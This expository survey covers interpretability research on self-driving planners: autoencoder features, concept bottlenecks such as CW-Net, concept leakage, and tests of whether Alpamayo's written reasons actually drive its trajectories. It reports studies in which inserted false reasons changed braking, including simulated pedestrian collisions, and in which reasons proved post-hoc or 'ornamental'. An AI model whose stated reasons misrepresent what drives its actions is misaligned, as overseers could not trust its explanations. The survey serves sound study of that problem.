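In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two planners on the NAVSIM benchmark. GTRS rates a large set of candidate trajectories, with separate outputs, called heads, for collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, making progress and other criteria. iPad repeatedly refines a set of proposals and predicts one overall score for each. The researchers inserted an autoencoder just before the scoring stage, so each candidate trajectory had its own list of feature strengths. For GTRS they chose 256 features, with 64 active at a time.

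They then worked out which features influenced which head, in three steps:

1. Attribution estimates the effect of every feature at once. It multiplies the slope of the score with respect to the feature by the difference between the feature's strength and its average: (∂f/∂z) × (z − z̄).
2. Patching measures the effect directly for the features with the largest estimates. It replaces a feature's strength with the average, runs the scoring again and records how far the score moves: |f(z) − f(z̄)|, with all other features unchanged.
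3. Pruning discards every connection whose effect on a head is below a set fraction of the largest effect on that head.

The remaining connections form a circuit. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had introduced circuits of such features for language models.

An invented collision-risk score, f = min(1, 2c), shows why the second step, patching, is necessary. Here c is the strength of a "car ahead" feature whose average is 0.1. If c is 0.3, the slope is 2 and attribution gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Patching gives the same answer, 0.6 − 0.2. If c is 1, the score is at its maximum and the slope is 0, so attribution gives 0 even though the feature's effect is at its largest, which patching measures as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Because patching covers only the features that attribution has ranked highly, it might never test a feature that usually pushes a score to its limit.

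In GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard examined a group of features that were active when a car was driving ahead. These features affected every head, including the one for traffic lights. The researchers singled out feature 58 and suggested that the planner had learned a spurious correlation, because a car close in front often coincides with a junction or a red light. If so, they traced causal confusion to a specific feature and output. The circuit also contained sensible connections, as the same features influenced the collision heads much more strongly when the analysis was repeated for trajectories that would hit the car ahead.

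The patching is stronger evidence that feature 58 influences the traffic-light score than that the feature's name is accurate. The researchers named features mainly by looking at the scenes that activated them most. If those scenes also contained junctions, feature 58 might respond to the junction rather than the car, and its effect on the traffic-light score would make sense. Testing the feature on an image edited to remove the car but keep the junction would help settle this.

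A feature can also be active without supporting the decision. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was strongly active but counted against the selected trajectory, which went straight. A list of active features describes what the network detected, but identifying which of them favoured the selected trajectory requires attribution.

Some heads are awkward to explain in this way. The traffic-light head gives its highest score when there is no traffic light. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners should score violations instead, so that a high score corresponds to something in the scene.

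Their clearest finding, which does not depend on the name of any feature, is that removing the image from iPad's rear camera did not change the feature activations. They also found no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera. In the scenes they examined, therefore, nothing visible only to the rear camera can explain this planner's choices. They suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM also ignore the rear camera.

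### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to correct GTRS's driving. They found that feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and that features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it and also affected several heads. They then set all three features to zero in every scene and evaluated the results with NAVSIM's own scoring rather than the planner's heads.

| Measure (higher is better) | Autoencoder, nothing removed | Three features removed |
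|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

GTRS without any autoencoder scored 0.524 overall, so the edited planner outscored the original too. It did so partly by driving more cautiously, since progress fell by 0.10. The traffic-light score hardly changed, so these results are not evidence that the removal repaired the "car ahead" coincidence.

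The feature selection is a weakness because Motzkus and Bernhard measured the gain on NAVSIM's evaluation data and describe no separate set of scenes for choosing the features. If they chose the features on the same scenes, the gain may be smaller on others. They also don't report the effect of removing three features at random.

Such a comparison would matter here because the autoencoder itself affected the score. With no features removed, TopK autoencoders of different sizes gave scores from 0.418 to 0.552, compared with 0.524 for the original planner. Altering the activations at this point in the network can evidently improve the score for reasons unrelated to a feature's meaning.

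The result is even weaker as an explanation, because the researchers do not say what features 177, 59 and 71 respond to. Marks and colleagues removed features from a text classifier only after a person had judged them irrelevant to the task. In the planner study, the researchers removed features because of their effect on the scores, so the planner improved without anyone learning what it had been getting wrong.

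### Simulated crashes and edited activations

Driving world models plan the car's path and predict how the scene will develop. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the activations of three such models into blocks. A block works like a feature but has up to four directions instead of one, because an object such as a car can vary in several ways.

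The study tested what the blocks represent against labelled images, which is stricter than looking at the strongest examples. For each kind of object, it compared the region where a block was active with the region the object occupied. It scored the overlap with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls if the block marks too much or too little. In the model SimWAM, the best block for cars (block 460) scored 0.38, so "car" describes it only loosely. A block for roads (block 952) scored 0.69. The labels did not include pedestrians, so the study cannot identify a pedestrian block.

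Tao and colleagues then tested edits to SimWAM in scenes where its plan led to a collision in simulation. In one, the planned path hit a box truck. Adding a direction within block 460 slowed the car and prevented the collision. In another, the path hit a delivery truck, and removing block 952 slowed and redirected the car. Each edit worked with three random seeds, and the collisions returned when the researchers restored the original activations.

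These effects on the plan are real, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the original collisions. The researchers had fitted the direction in block 460 on a separate scene to favour slowing, so its slowing the car is unsurprising. It also worked when they applied it outside the region of the image that contained the truck. Three random directions within the same block failed to prevent the collision, which shows that the choice of direction mattered. The evidence for block 952 is weaker because one of three random alternatives also avoided contact.

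The edits were also very large, changing the activations by 10.34 times their original size in the first scene and 2.54 times in the second. Removing a block can change the activations by more than their original size because the blocks' contributions partly cancel, like the parts contributing 5 and −5 in the previous section.

The two scenes come from a set of 16 crash cases in SimWAM and a second model. For each case, Tao and colleagues searched over blocks, directions and strengths for an edit that worked, then tested it on the same scene. The chosen edits prevented contact with all three seeds in only 11 cases, and in only six of those did the plans also pass every driving-quality check with every seed. The car followed one four-second plan without replanning, and the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so the simulation could not show what would have happened next.

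### Would random features do as well?

The scrambled-weights test showed that some heat maps did not depend on what a network had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, training autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. A feature can therefore have a clear description even when the network has learned nothing.

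Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact. They fixed some parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling for the planner studies because it concerns interventions. A successful edit does not prove that the autoencoder found the network's own features. The autoencoders in that row had 32 features per unit, so some random directions may have been close to useful ones by chance. Gagvani and colleagues used only one feature per unit, which makes such chance matches less likely, but a partly random autoencoder would still be a useful comparison for feature 137.

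The features may also not be repeatable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. In one with 131,000 features, only 30 percent were shared across seeds, and the TopK type depended more on the seed than an older type did. They recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

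In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features came back almost every time, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

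Together, the unstable features covered much the same range of activations in every run, so they were not just noise either. Two runs can divide the same information differently, like the two splits of the pedestrian and cyclist weights in the previous section, but raising a "sum" feature is a different experiment from raising a "pedestrian" feature. This reply is therefore a stronger defense of the information in the features than of the names of individual ones. Gagvani and colleagues used a single seed, and retraining their small autoencoder with other seeds would show whether feature 137 is stable.

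Every autoencoder also fails to reproduce some of the variation in the activations. The one that Motzkus and Bernhard chose for GTRS reproduced 99.5 percent of it, but inserting the autoencoder lowered the driving score from 0.524 to about 0.497, so the missing half a percent evidently contained something the planner used. Tao and colleagues' method missed much more, reproducing 86 percent of the variation in one world model and only 67 percent in SimWAM. They added their edits to the original activations, which kept the unreproduced part in place during the experiments, but a third of SimWAM's variation still has no description and could include a signal about a pedestrian.

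The best answer to these doubts comes from research on robot arms. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) fixed a list of possible feature names in advance, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "arm going down next". They used a rule to assign names on one set of recordings and kept a name only if it still fitted on others. They then held single features at a high value while the robot moved in a closed-loop simulation. In one model, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. Random features of equal strength had no such effect.

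Those results are far stronger than a 61 percent match, and they show that the weakness is not inherent to autoencoders. A comparable study of a planner would define "pedestrian about to enter the lane" beforehand, test that label on drives not used to choose it, and then raise and lower the feature while a simulated car drives. Moving an arm down may be easier to isolate than braking, though, because a planner has many reasons to brake.

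Even automatic descriptions can be tested on new examples. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, had a vision-language model watch video clips and describe features that an autoencoder had found in a robot controller. They measured how well the descriptions identified other clips in which the features were active, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The descriptions scored 0.76 on average, and shuffled descriptions scored 0.58. One plausible description, of an open gripper approaching a pot, scored only 0.42. The features predicted the robot's failures about as well as the raw activations did (0.81 against 0.80), so the autoencoder's benefit in this case was providing features that could be named.

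### From features back to weights

All these methods explain activations. An autoencoder's weights are not part of the planner, which can drive without the autoencoder. To connect a feature to the planner's parameters, we have to combine the feature's direction with the planner weights that act on it.

In the two-unit example, the "car ahead" feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If a unit in the next layer has weights of 2 and −1, increasing the feature's strength by 1 adds 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 to the unit's input. This sum is the feature's immediate effect on that unit. If the weights are 4 and −3, the effect is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, even though both weights are larger in magnitude.

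Attribution extends the calculation over several layers. The slope ∂f/∂z combines the feature's direction with all the weights between it and the score, for the ReLUs that are on in that scene. Motzkus and Bernhard also used a related method that starts from the score and divides it among the features in proportion to their contributions:

relevance of feature i = (zᵢwᵢ / sum of all zⱼwⱼ) × relevance of the output

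Suppose a score of 2 comes from two features with strengths of 2 and 1 and weights of 1.5 and −1. Multiplying each strength by its weight gives contributions of 3 and −1. These add up to the score, so each feature's relevance equals its contribution. Because the strengths change from scene to scene, the result explains only this one decision.

In the same way, multiplying feature 137's direction by the weights of the layers that compute the 50 proposals would show which planned accelerations it lowers. Doing this with the layers that score the proposals would show whether it also changes which proposal is chosen. Steering measured only the combined effect.

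Tracing a feature backwards is harder because many more layers lie between it and the camera. Motzkus and Bernhard extended their calculation back to the image and drew a heat map for each feature. They warn that the convolutional layers in GTRS can produce a bright patch in the centre of the map whatever the feature represents. The maps also don't identify the earlier weights that turned the marked pixels into the feature. The method of Cao and colleagues from the previous section links parts of the weights to features, but they tested it on language models.

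## A robotaxi planner made to decide through named concepts

Motzkus, Bernhard and the other groups found features first and named them afterwards, so any of the names could be wrong. To build a concept bottleneck, engineers instead choose named concepts in advance, train one part of a network to score each one, and give the next part only those scores. In a bird classifier, the first part might score "striped chest" and "white throat", and the second would predict the species from those scores.

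Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional applied this idea to a planner on a real car and called the result CW-Net, for Concept-Wrapper Network. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026. The measurements of CW-Net below come from the preprint unless otherwise noted.

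### From activations to concepts to a trajectory

CW-Net wraps a modified version of DriveIRL, a planner that Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested on the Las Vegas Strip. DriveIRL does not receive camera images. Other software detects the road users and gives the planner their type, position and speed, along with a map, the route and the car's own motion. The 2022 version then worked in three steps:

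1. Hand-written code generated candidate trajectories along the route, usually 50 to 150 of them, with accelerations ranging from −5.0 m/s² (a hard brake) to 1.5 m/s².
2. A safety filter discarded any candidate that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of a vehicle ahead, assuming that the other vehicles braked hard and that the car itself braked after one second.
3. A neural network scored the remaining candidates, and the car followed the one with the highest score.

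Only the third step was learned. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained the network to give high scores to candidates that resembled what a skilled human driver had done.

For each candidate τ, the network's earlier layers compute a list of activations, h(scene, τ). In the original planner, a last layer r turns the list into a score. CW-Net replaces r with two new parts, c and s:

original: choose the τ with the highest r(h(scene, τ))

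CW-Net: choose the τ with the highest s(c(h(scene, τ)))

Here c is the concept classifier, which turns the activations into a score for each named concept, and s is a new scoring layer that takes those scores as input. Kenny and colleagues kept the weights of h unchanged. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and designed it to mimic the original planner's decisions. The first eight concepts match the tags that Phan-Minh and colleagues had used to sort their recordings, such as left turns, intersections and being stopped, and another concept is "close to cyclist".

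The researchers also built a parallel variant. Its concept classifier reads the same activations, but its scores have no influence on the driving.

### Three puzzling stops on a test track

In the first track test, the car stopped near a passenger drop-off zone, apparently because of the zone, but the explanation given was parked vehicles. This test used the parallel variant, so the concept could not have caused the stop. The classifier had found information about stopped vehicles in the planner's activations, which is the same kind of evidence as a feature that is active while a car brakes. Removing the parked vehicles and leaving the drop-off zone in place would distinguish between the two explanations.

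In the second test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the problem (Tomov, 2026, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*). The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped again. CW-Net's display indicated that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none.

Removing the cone rules it out as a necessary cause, but does not show that the imaginary vehicle made the car stop. To test this, the researchers could have set the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero at the same spot and checked whether the car drove on. They report no test in which they overrode concept scores. Running the original planner there would also help. If the car did not stop, the imaginary vehicle would have come from the new concept classifier and not from the planner that CW-Net is supposed to explain.

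In the third test, the car consistently stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver took this to mean that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and that a rule-based backup had stopped the car. Tomov adds that the car's other software had detected the cyclist correctly, so the planner had the information but did not act on it.

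This is the most useful of the three results. An outside observer would have seen the car stop for cyclists every time, but only the backup prevented the planner's choice from causing a collision. The low concept score raised the suspicion, but the planned trajectory is better evidence, because a low score could also mean that the classifier had missed a cyclist whose presence affected the other scores.

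Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth case because the trajectory generator, not a concept, had caused the braking. If every candidate trajectory slows down, the car will slow down regardless of the concept scores.

In the track tests, another layer, called Lab2Car, sat between the planner and the car. It treats the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch, uses the map and the predicted movements of other road users to limit where the car may be at each moment, and computes a smooth trajectory within those limits (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024, *Lab2Car*). In that paper's simulations with a different planner, adding the limits for moving road users reduced front collisions from 0.063 per scenario to 0.010 or less. Kenny and colleagues do not say whether Lab2Car was the backup that stopped for the cyclist.

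Heim and colleagues also demonstrated a way to find out which layer is responsible for a stop. On a test track, a safety driver had to take over twice because the car failed to stop for a vehicle ahead while Lab2Car was using only the limits from the map. The researchers recomputed the same moment with the other limits switched on and found that the car would have stopped. If a car did stop, an investigator can switch off one layer at a time in a simulation and see when the braking disappears.

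### Good driving with unreliable labels

Tomov reports that CW-Net performed within 1 percent of leading planners on a driving benchmark. Adding the concepts therefore barely reduced average driving quality. CW-Net and the original planner may still make different decisions, since two planners can have equal scores and brake in different scenes.

The concept classifier did much worse, with an accuracy of 54 percent. It detected 77 percent of the concepts that were present (its recall), but only 23 percent of its detections were correct (its precision). If these figures held for a single concept present in 100 scenes, the classifier would detect it in 77 of them and also report it in about 258 scenes where it was absent.

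The preprint's figures don't support MIT News's claim that the large set of labelled examples made concept detection accurate. They also affect how much can be concluded from the track tests. Three well-chosen stops show that the explanations can be right, but with this precision it matters how often they are right across all stops, including ordinary ones.

A false label can still faithfully explain the planner's decision. If the classifier wrongly gives "approaching stopped vehicle" a high score, and that score makes a stopping trajectory win, the label correctly identifies why the planner chose to stop. This may be what happened in the cone test. But a false label can also appear on the display when other scores decide the outcome, and the display alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

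### How explanations changed people's expectations

MIT News reports that CW-Net helped the safety driver predict how the car would behave in surprising situations. Tomov writes that the driver became more careful around the cyclist after learning about the cyclist score. This caution was right because the driver had been relying on a planner that would not have stopped.

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study in which 120 people rated how much they agreed with an incorrect account of the car's behaviour. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them, so the explanations clearly changed what people believed. But the study tested whether correct explanations persuade people, and incorrect ones might persuade them equally well. Showing some participants the wrong concept would test whether they can tell the difference, which they would need to do because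 the classifier is wrong so often.

Results for other concept models are mixed. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 705 people either classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent or told apart two species of sparrow. Some worked alone, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw its concepts, and some could change the concepts and see how the answer changed.

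| Support | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of support were not statistically significant. For a safety driver, the cases where the model is wrong matter most. In the email task, people who saw the concepts were right in 68 percent of those cases, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the answer. In the sparrow task, showing the concepts had no significant benefit when the model was wrong.

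About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. In both tasks, those who changed them were less inclined than people who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Bogani and colleagues suggest that inaccurate concepts may undermine trust. For the driver near the cyclist, trusting the system less was an improvement, but drivers may learn to ignore a display that is often wrong. A driver also has much less time to examine a label than someone reading an email.

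### Does the named concept cause the stop?

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful", which "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. The researchers contrast this with explanations in ordinary language, such as the written reasons some driving models produce, which may be easy to understand but inaccurate.

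CW-Net's design does have an advantage over heat maps. A heat map can highlight a region that the network never used, whereas CW-Net chooses between candidates using only the concept scores, so its choice would stay the same if all the scores did.

Tomov's claim is too broad because the scores only determine which candidate the planner selects. A backup stopped the car in the cyclist test, and the trajectory generator stopped it in the omitted case. The claim also does not apply to the parallel variant used in the test with the parked vehicles.

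Even when a concept score does determine the choice, the score may contain more than its name suggests. Suppose the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.90 when the car approaches a parked van, and 0.95 when a pedestrian is standing beside the van. Suppose also that the scoring layer prefers a stopping trajectory whenever

100 × (score − 0.92) > 0

With only the van, the left side is −2 and the car drives on. With the pedestrian there too, it is +3 and the car stops. The display shows "approaching stopped vehicle" in both cases. The decision was computed using that score, but the car stopped because of the pedestrian. Researchers call this leakage. Rounding both scores to 1 would reveal the leakage, because the car would then stop for the van with or without the pedestrian.

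The formula for choosing a trajectory suggests that CW-Net needs some leakage. A correct yes-or-no label for whether a cyclist is nearby would be the same for every candidate trajectory, because it describes the scene. Concepts such as turning left can separate some candidates, but two that brake at 2.0 and 2.5 m/s² may well share all their labels. They would then tie if the scoring layer received only correct yes-or-no labels. To rank one above the other, the layer has to use differences in the concept scores that the concept names do not describe.

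### How concept scores leak

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The researchers trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The correct answer to both concepts was always no, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

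This was possible because the scores varied by degree. An image that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher score than one that looks nothing like it, and these small differences help identify the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept network first, without reference to odd and even numbers. Training a concept classifier on its labels alone, separately from the decision, therefore does not always prevent leakage.

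High concept accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model decides using only the named concepts either. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that identified every concept in a set of artificial images correctly and made every final decision correctly. When they replaced the concept scores with the true yes-or-no values, one model still made every decision correctly, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33 percent because it had been relying on other information in the scores.

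Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by how much more a concept's score reveals about the final decision than the true concept does:

leakage = (information in the score about the decision − information in the true concept about the decision) / total uncertainty about the decision

Negative values count as zero. Leakage increased when the concepts had too little weight in training, when the scores could express more than yes or no, and when the final layer was too simple for the task. It also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when concepts that the task needed were removed. A driving planner is likely to be missing needed concepts, because no short list covers everything that matters on a street.

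*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly affect a model's performance. CW-Net's results fit this pattern. Its new scoring layer had a "ranker accuracy" of 94 to 95 percent, even though the precision of the concepts was 23 percent. If the layer relied on what the concepts mean, such poor labels should have made it hard to rank trajectories well. These results don't prove leakage, because many candidates may be easy to rank and precision depends on the detection threshold the researchers chose.

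*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers give each image the concept labels of another image and retrain the model. The labels then contain no information about the image, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than guessing. One existing type of model did far better because its final layer extracted information from continuous concept scores. For CW-Net, the simplest direct test would be to replace the scores with true yes-or-no values and measure how the driving changes. A large drop in driving performance would demonstrate leakage, although Parisini and colleagues caution that good results would not rule it out.

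### Can a leaky explanation still be useful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary whenever the list of concepts is incomplete. It compares two models that identified bird species from 22 concepts. The model that used only the concepts was right 47.6 percent of the time, while the one that also had 500 unnamed activations was right 73.3 percent of the time. Both detected the concepts about equally well.

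The leaky model also used the concepts in much the same way as the stricter one. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.31 of the five matched. Two versions of the stricter model that differed only in their random seed shared 4.45. He concludes that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the stricter model's explanation would also be partial if the list were incomplete.

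This is a good defence of such models, but it depends on how they are trained. Espinosa Zarlenga added a training term that rewards the right answer when all concepts are set to their true values. Without this term, the overlap fell to 2.01 of five. A planner could be trained with a similar term, and researchers could test whether it worked by overriding the concepts.

A partial explanation may be enough for an engineer looking for faults. The cyclist score led the researchers to check the planned trajectory, which revealed the fault whether or not the score reflected only cyclists. But a partial explanation may omit the factor that mattered in a crash, and the display does not show that anything is missing.

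### What lies before the concepts

CW-Net's explanations apply to the wrapped planner. MIT News notes that the method leaves the original model unaltered. This is true of the frozen layers, but a new classifier and a new scoring layer make the decision. The explanations therefore describe the planner driving the car only if the company uses CW-Net in the car. If the company keeps the original planner and uses CW-Net only to interpret it, the explanations describe an imitation of that planner and are only as accurate as the imitation is in a given scene.

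CW-Net also does not explain why a concept scores highly. In the cone test, Tomov attributes the imaginary vehicle to the planner's past training data, but the display cannot show which recordings were responsible or what in the scene raised the score. It might have been the shape of the road, the car's low speed or a mistake by the detection software. What raised the score depends on the frozen layers, whose weights CW-Net does not interpret. An experimenter could look for the cause by changing the planner's inputs one at a time and watching the score for "approaching stopped vehicle".

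## Alpamayo, a driving model that writes down its reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text, writes a reason in ordinary language and outputs a trajectory. Unlike CW-Net, it is not limited to naming concepts from a list its engineers wrote. Much of the research on whether such written reasons are faithful has used NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, whose weights anyone can download. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first model, which NVIDIA also calls Alpamayo 1. Alpamayo 1.5 followed in 2026.

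An Alpamayo model approaching a crossing might write "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and plan a trajectory that stops the car. A passenger who reads the sentence cannot tell whether it helped produce the stop, or whether the model planned the stop from the images and wrote a sentence that fits it.

### Two routes from the image to the brake

Alpamayo 1.5 has two main parts. According to i-SCOOP's *Alpamayo 1.5 is not just another driving model*, the larger part has 8.2 billion parameters and the smaller part, the action expert, has 2.3 billion. The larger part is a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason. It processes tokens, which are pieces of an image, of the motion history or of a text, each represented by a list of numbers. They come in a fixed order:

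camera images → recent motion → reason → trajectory

Each item can depend on everything before it. The model writes the reason one token at a time. The action expert then starts from random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second. Simple mechanics turns these pairs into a 6.4-second trajectory, much as in the single-camera planner of the first section.

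*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the action expert uses attention to read the numbers Cosmos-Reason has stored for the words, rather than the text itself, and that it also reads the image features. A pedestrian in the image can therefore affect braking either directly or through the sentence. Unlike CW-Net, whose scoring layer received only concept scores, Alpamayo's design does not require the decision to depend on the words.

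Because of the direct route, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn about after-the-fact rationalisation. Their survey of 171 papers, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, notes that a text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action head produced the action.

### How Alpamayo learned to give reasons

NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate written reasons from a dataset called Chain of Causation. For each recorded scene, a person or an automatic labelling system identifies when the driver made a decision and what influenced it. The labeller then chooses at most one of seven speed decisions, such as yielding, and one of eight steering decisions, and writes a sentence linking them to the influences. The sentence may mention only things visible before the decision. In earlier datasets, NVIDIA's researchers had found reasons such as "sunny weather" and references to events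 that happened after the decision.

These rules remove many bad explanations, but each label is still a labeller's opinion of why a human driver braked. A network trained to reproduce these labels learns to write sensible reasons for human driving, but the training doesn't compare those reasons with the network's own calculations.

A second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. One reward comes from a large reasoning model that grades the quality of the written reason. Another measures whether the reason and the trajectory agree. *CausalDriveBench* lists the remaining rewards, which depend on distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion. This stage raised the quality score by 45 percent and the measured agreement by 37 percent.

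However, rewarding agreement can make the trajectory match the written sentence more often without making it depend on that sentence. Suppose a pedestrian is ahead, the model writes "stop" and the trajectory stops. The reward is the same whether the word influenced the trajectory or the model derived both from the image.

The reward may also make the model worse at reasoning about causes. Alpamayo 1.5 correctly answered only 36.9 percent of the questions in *CausalDriveBench* about causes in driving scenes, compared with 70.6 percent for a general-purpose Cosmos-Reason model. The researchers suggest that rewarding agreement ties the model's reasoning to ordinary driving and penalises correct reasoning about unusual situations, but they compared only three models and retrained none of them. Part of the gap may come from the answer format, because Alpamayo scored below the 45.8 percent expected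 from guessing and the researchers counted answers they could not parse as wrong.

NVIDIA's paper on R1 describes the reinforcement learning stage, but the researchers who later tested the published R1 weights describe them as trained without it. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with it. Comparing the two models is the closest thing to a test of what reinforcement learning does, but Nguyen and colleagues note that 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data.

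### Inserting a reason to brake

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber replaced the model's reason with their own text and kept the images, the motion history and the random numbers the same. They recomputed the stored numbers as if the model had written the new text. As a control, they put the model's own reason back in by the same method, and the trajectory did not change at all.

The main test used an empty street in the CARLA simulator. One inserted reason was "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane." The table gives the average change in how far forward the model planned to drive in the next two seconds.

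| Inserted reason | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.346 m | −0.043 m |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.391 m | −0.066 m |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.083 m | +0.051 m |

For Alpamayo 1.5, both braking reasons had a Cohen's d of about −1.0, so the average effect was about as large as its standard deviation. R1's response to the same reasons, measured in metres, was six to eight times smaller.

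When the researchers let Alpamayo 1.5 drive and inserted the reason at every step, the effect accumulated. With the stationary-car text, the car was 2.1 metres behind its normal position after two seconds and 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. Each new plan started from a lower speed. The motion history also showed the car already slowing, which can make models with causal confusion slow further, so the text may not directly account for all 20 metres.

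ORION, a model from another group that answers three questions about the scene before it plans, responded very differently. The text influenced its driving, but not through the text's meaning. A text about a pedestrian blocking the lane made it drive faster, at 8.17 m/s on average instead of 6.45. One of ORION's own texts made it slow down, but shuffling the words in that text had almost the same effect. Filling the answers with the word "depicts" shortened the planned path about twice as much as the original text did, and 150 repetitions of that word in each answer shortened it by 3.7 metres at three seconds.

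Comparing only the texts with the trajectories would have reversed the models' ranking. ORION's text and driving agreed on 74 to 100 percent of the road, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 13 percent at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car, because the model had already slowed to a crawl but was still writing that it should brake. ORION's text and trajectory agreed so often because the image affected both.

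ORION's training data came from CARLA, but CARLA's images look different from the real footage NVIDIA used to train Alpamayo. Alpamayo may therefore have extracted less from these images and relied more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of their Alpamayo effects as an upper limit.

### When the words contradict the picture

An empty street gives the model little visual evidence against braking. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the opposite test, placing an obstacle on the simulated road and repeatedly inserting "accelerate because the road is clear" as the model's reason. Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time without the inserted reason, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped in every trial when a stopped car filled the lane.

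These collisions are the clearest evidence that Alpamayo's words can affect its braking. They also show a danger in making a model follow its written reasons closely, because a false sentence can then cause a crash.

*CausalDriveBench* reports the opposite result, using a real scene in which a car accelerates through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's written reason with five others: a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, a red light requiring emergency braking, accelerating through, turning left and turning right. Alpamayo 1.5 produced almost the same trajectory each time. Hiding the images, the motion history or both made no difference. OpenREAD, another driving model, did respond to the inserted reasons once the images were hidden. The researchers conclude that the written reason is "ornamental".

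Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used real driving events in the format for which NVIDIA built Alpamayo. They edited the model's own reason in five ways and measured the average distance between the old and new trajectories. Any change of wording might shift the output slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a rewording with the same meaning:

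effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after the rewording

| Edit to the reason | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0.005 m | 0.219 m |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.098 m | 0.027 m |
| Use the decision from another scene | 0.475 m | 0.070 m |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 0.639 m | 0.483 m |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 0.600 m | 0.101 m |

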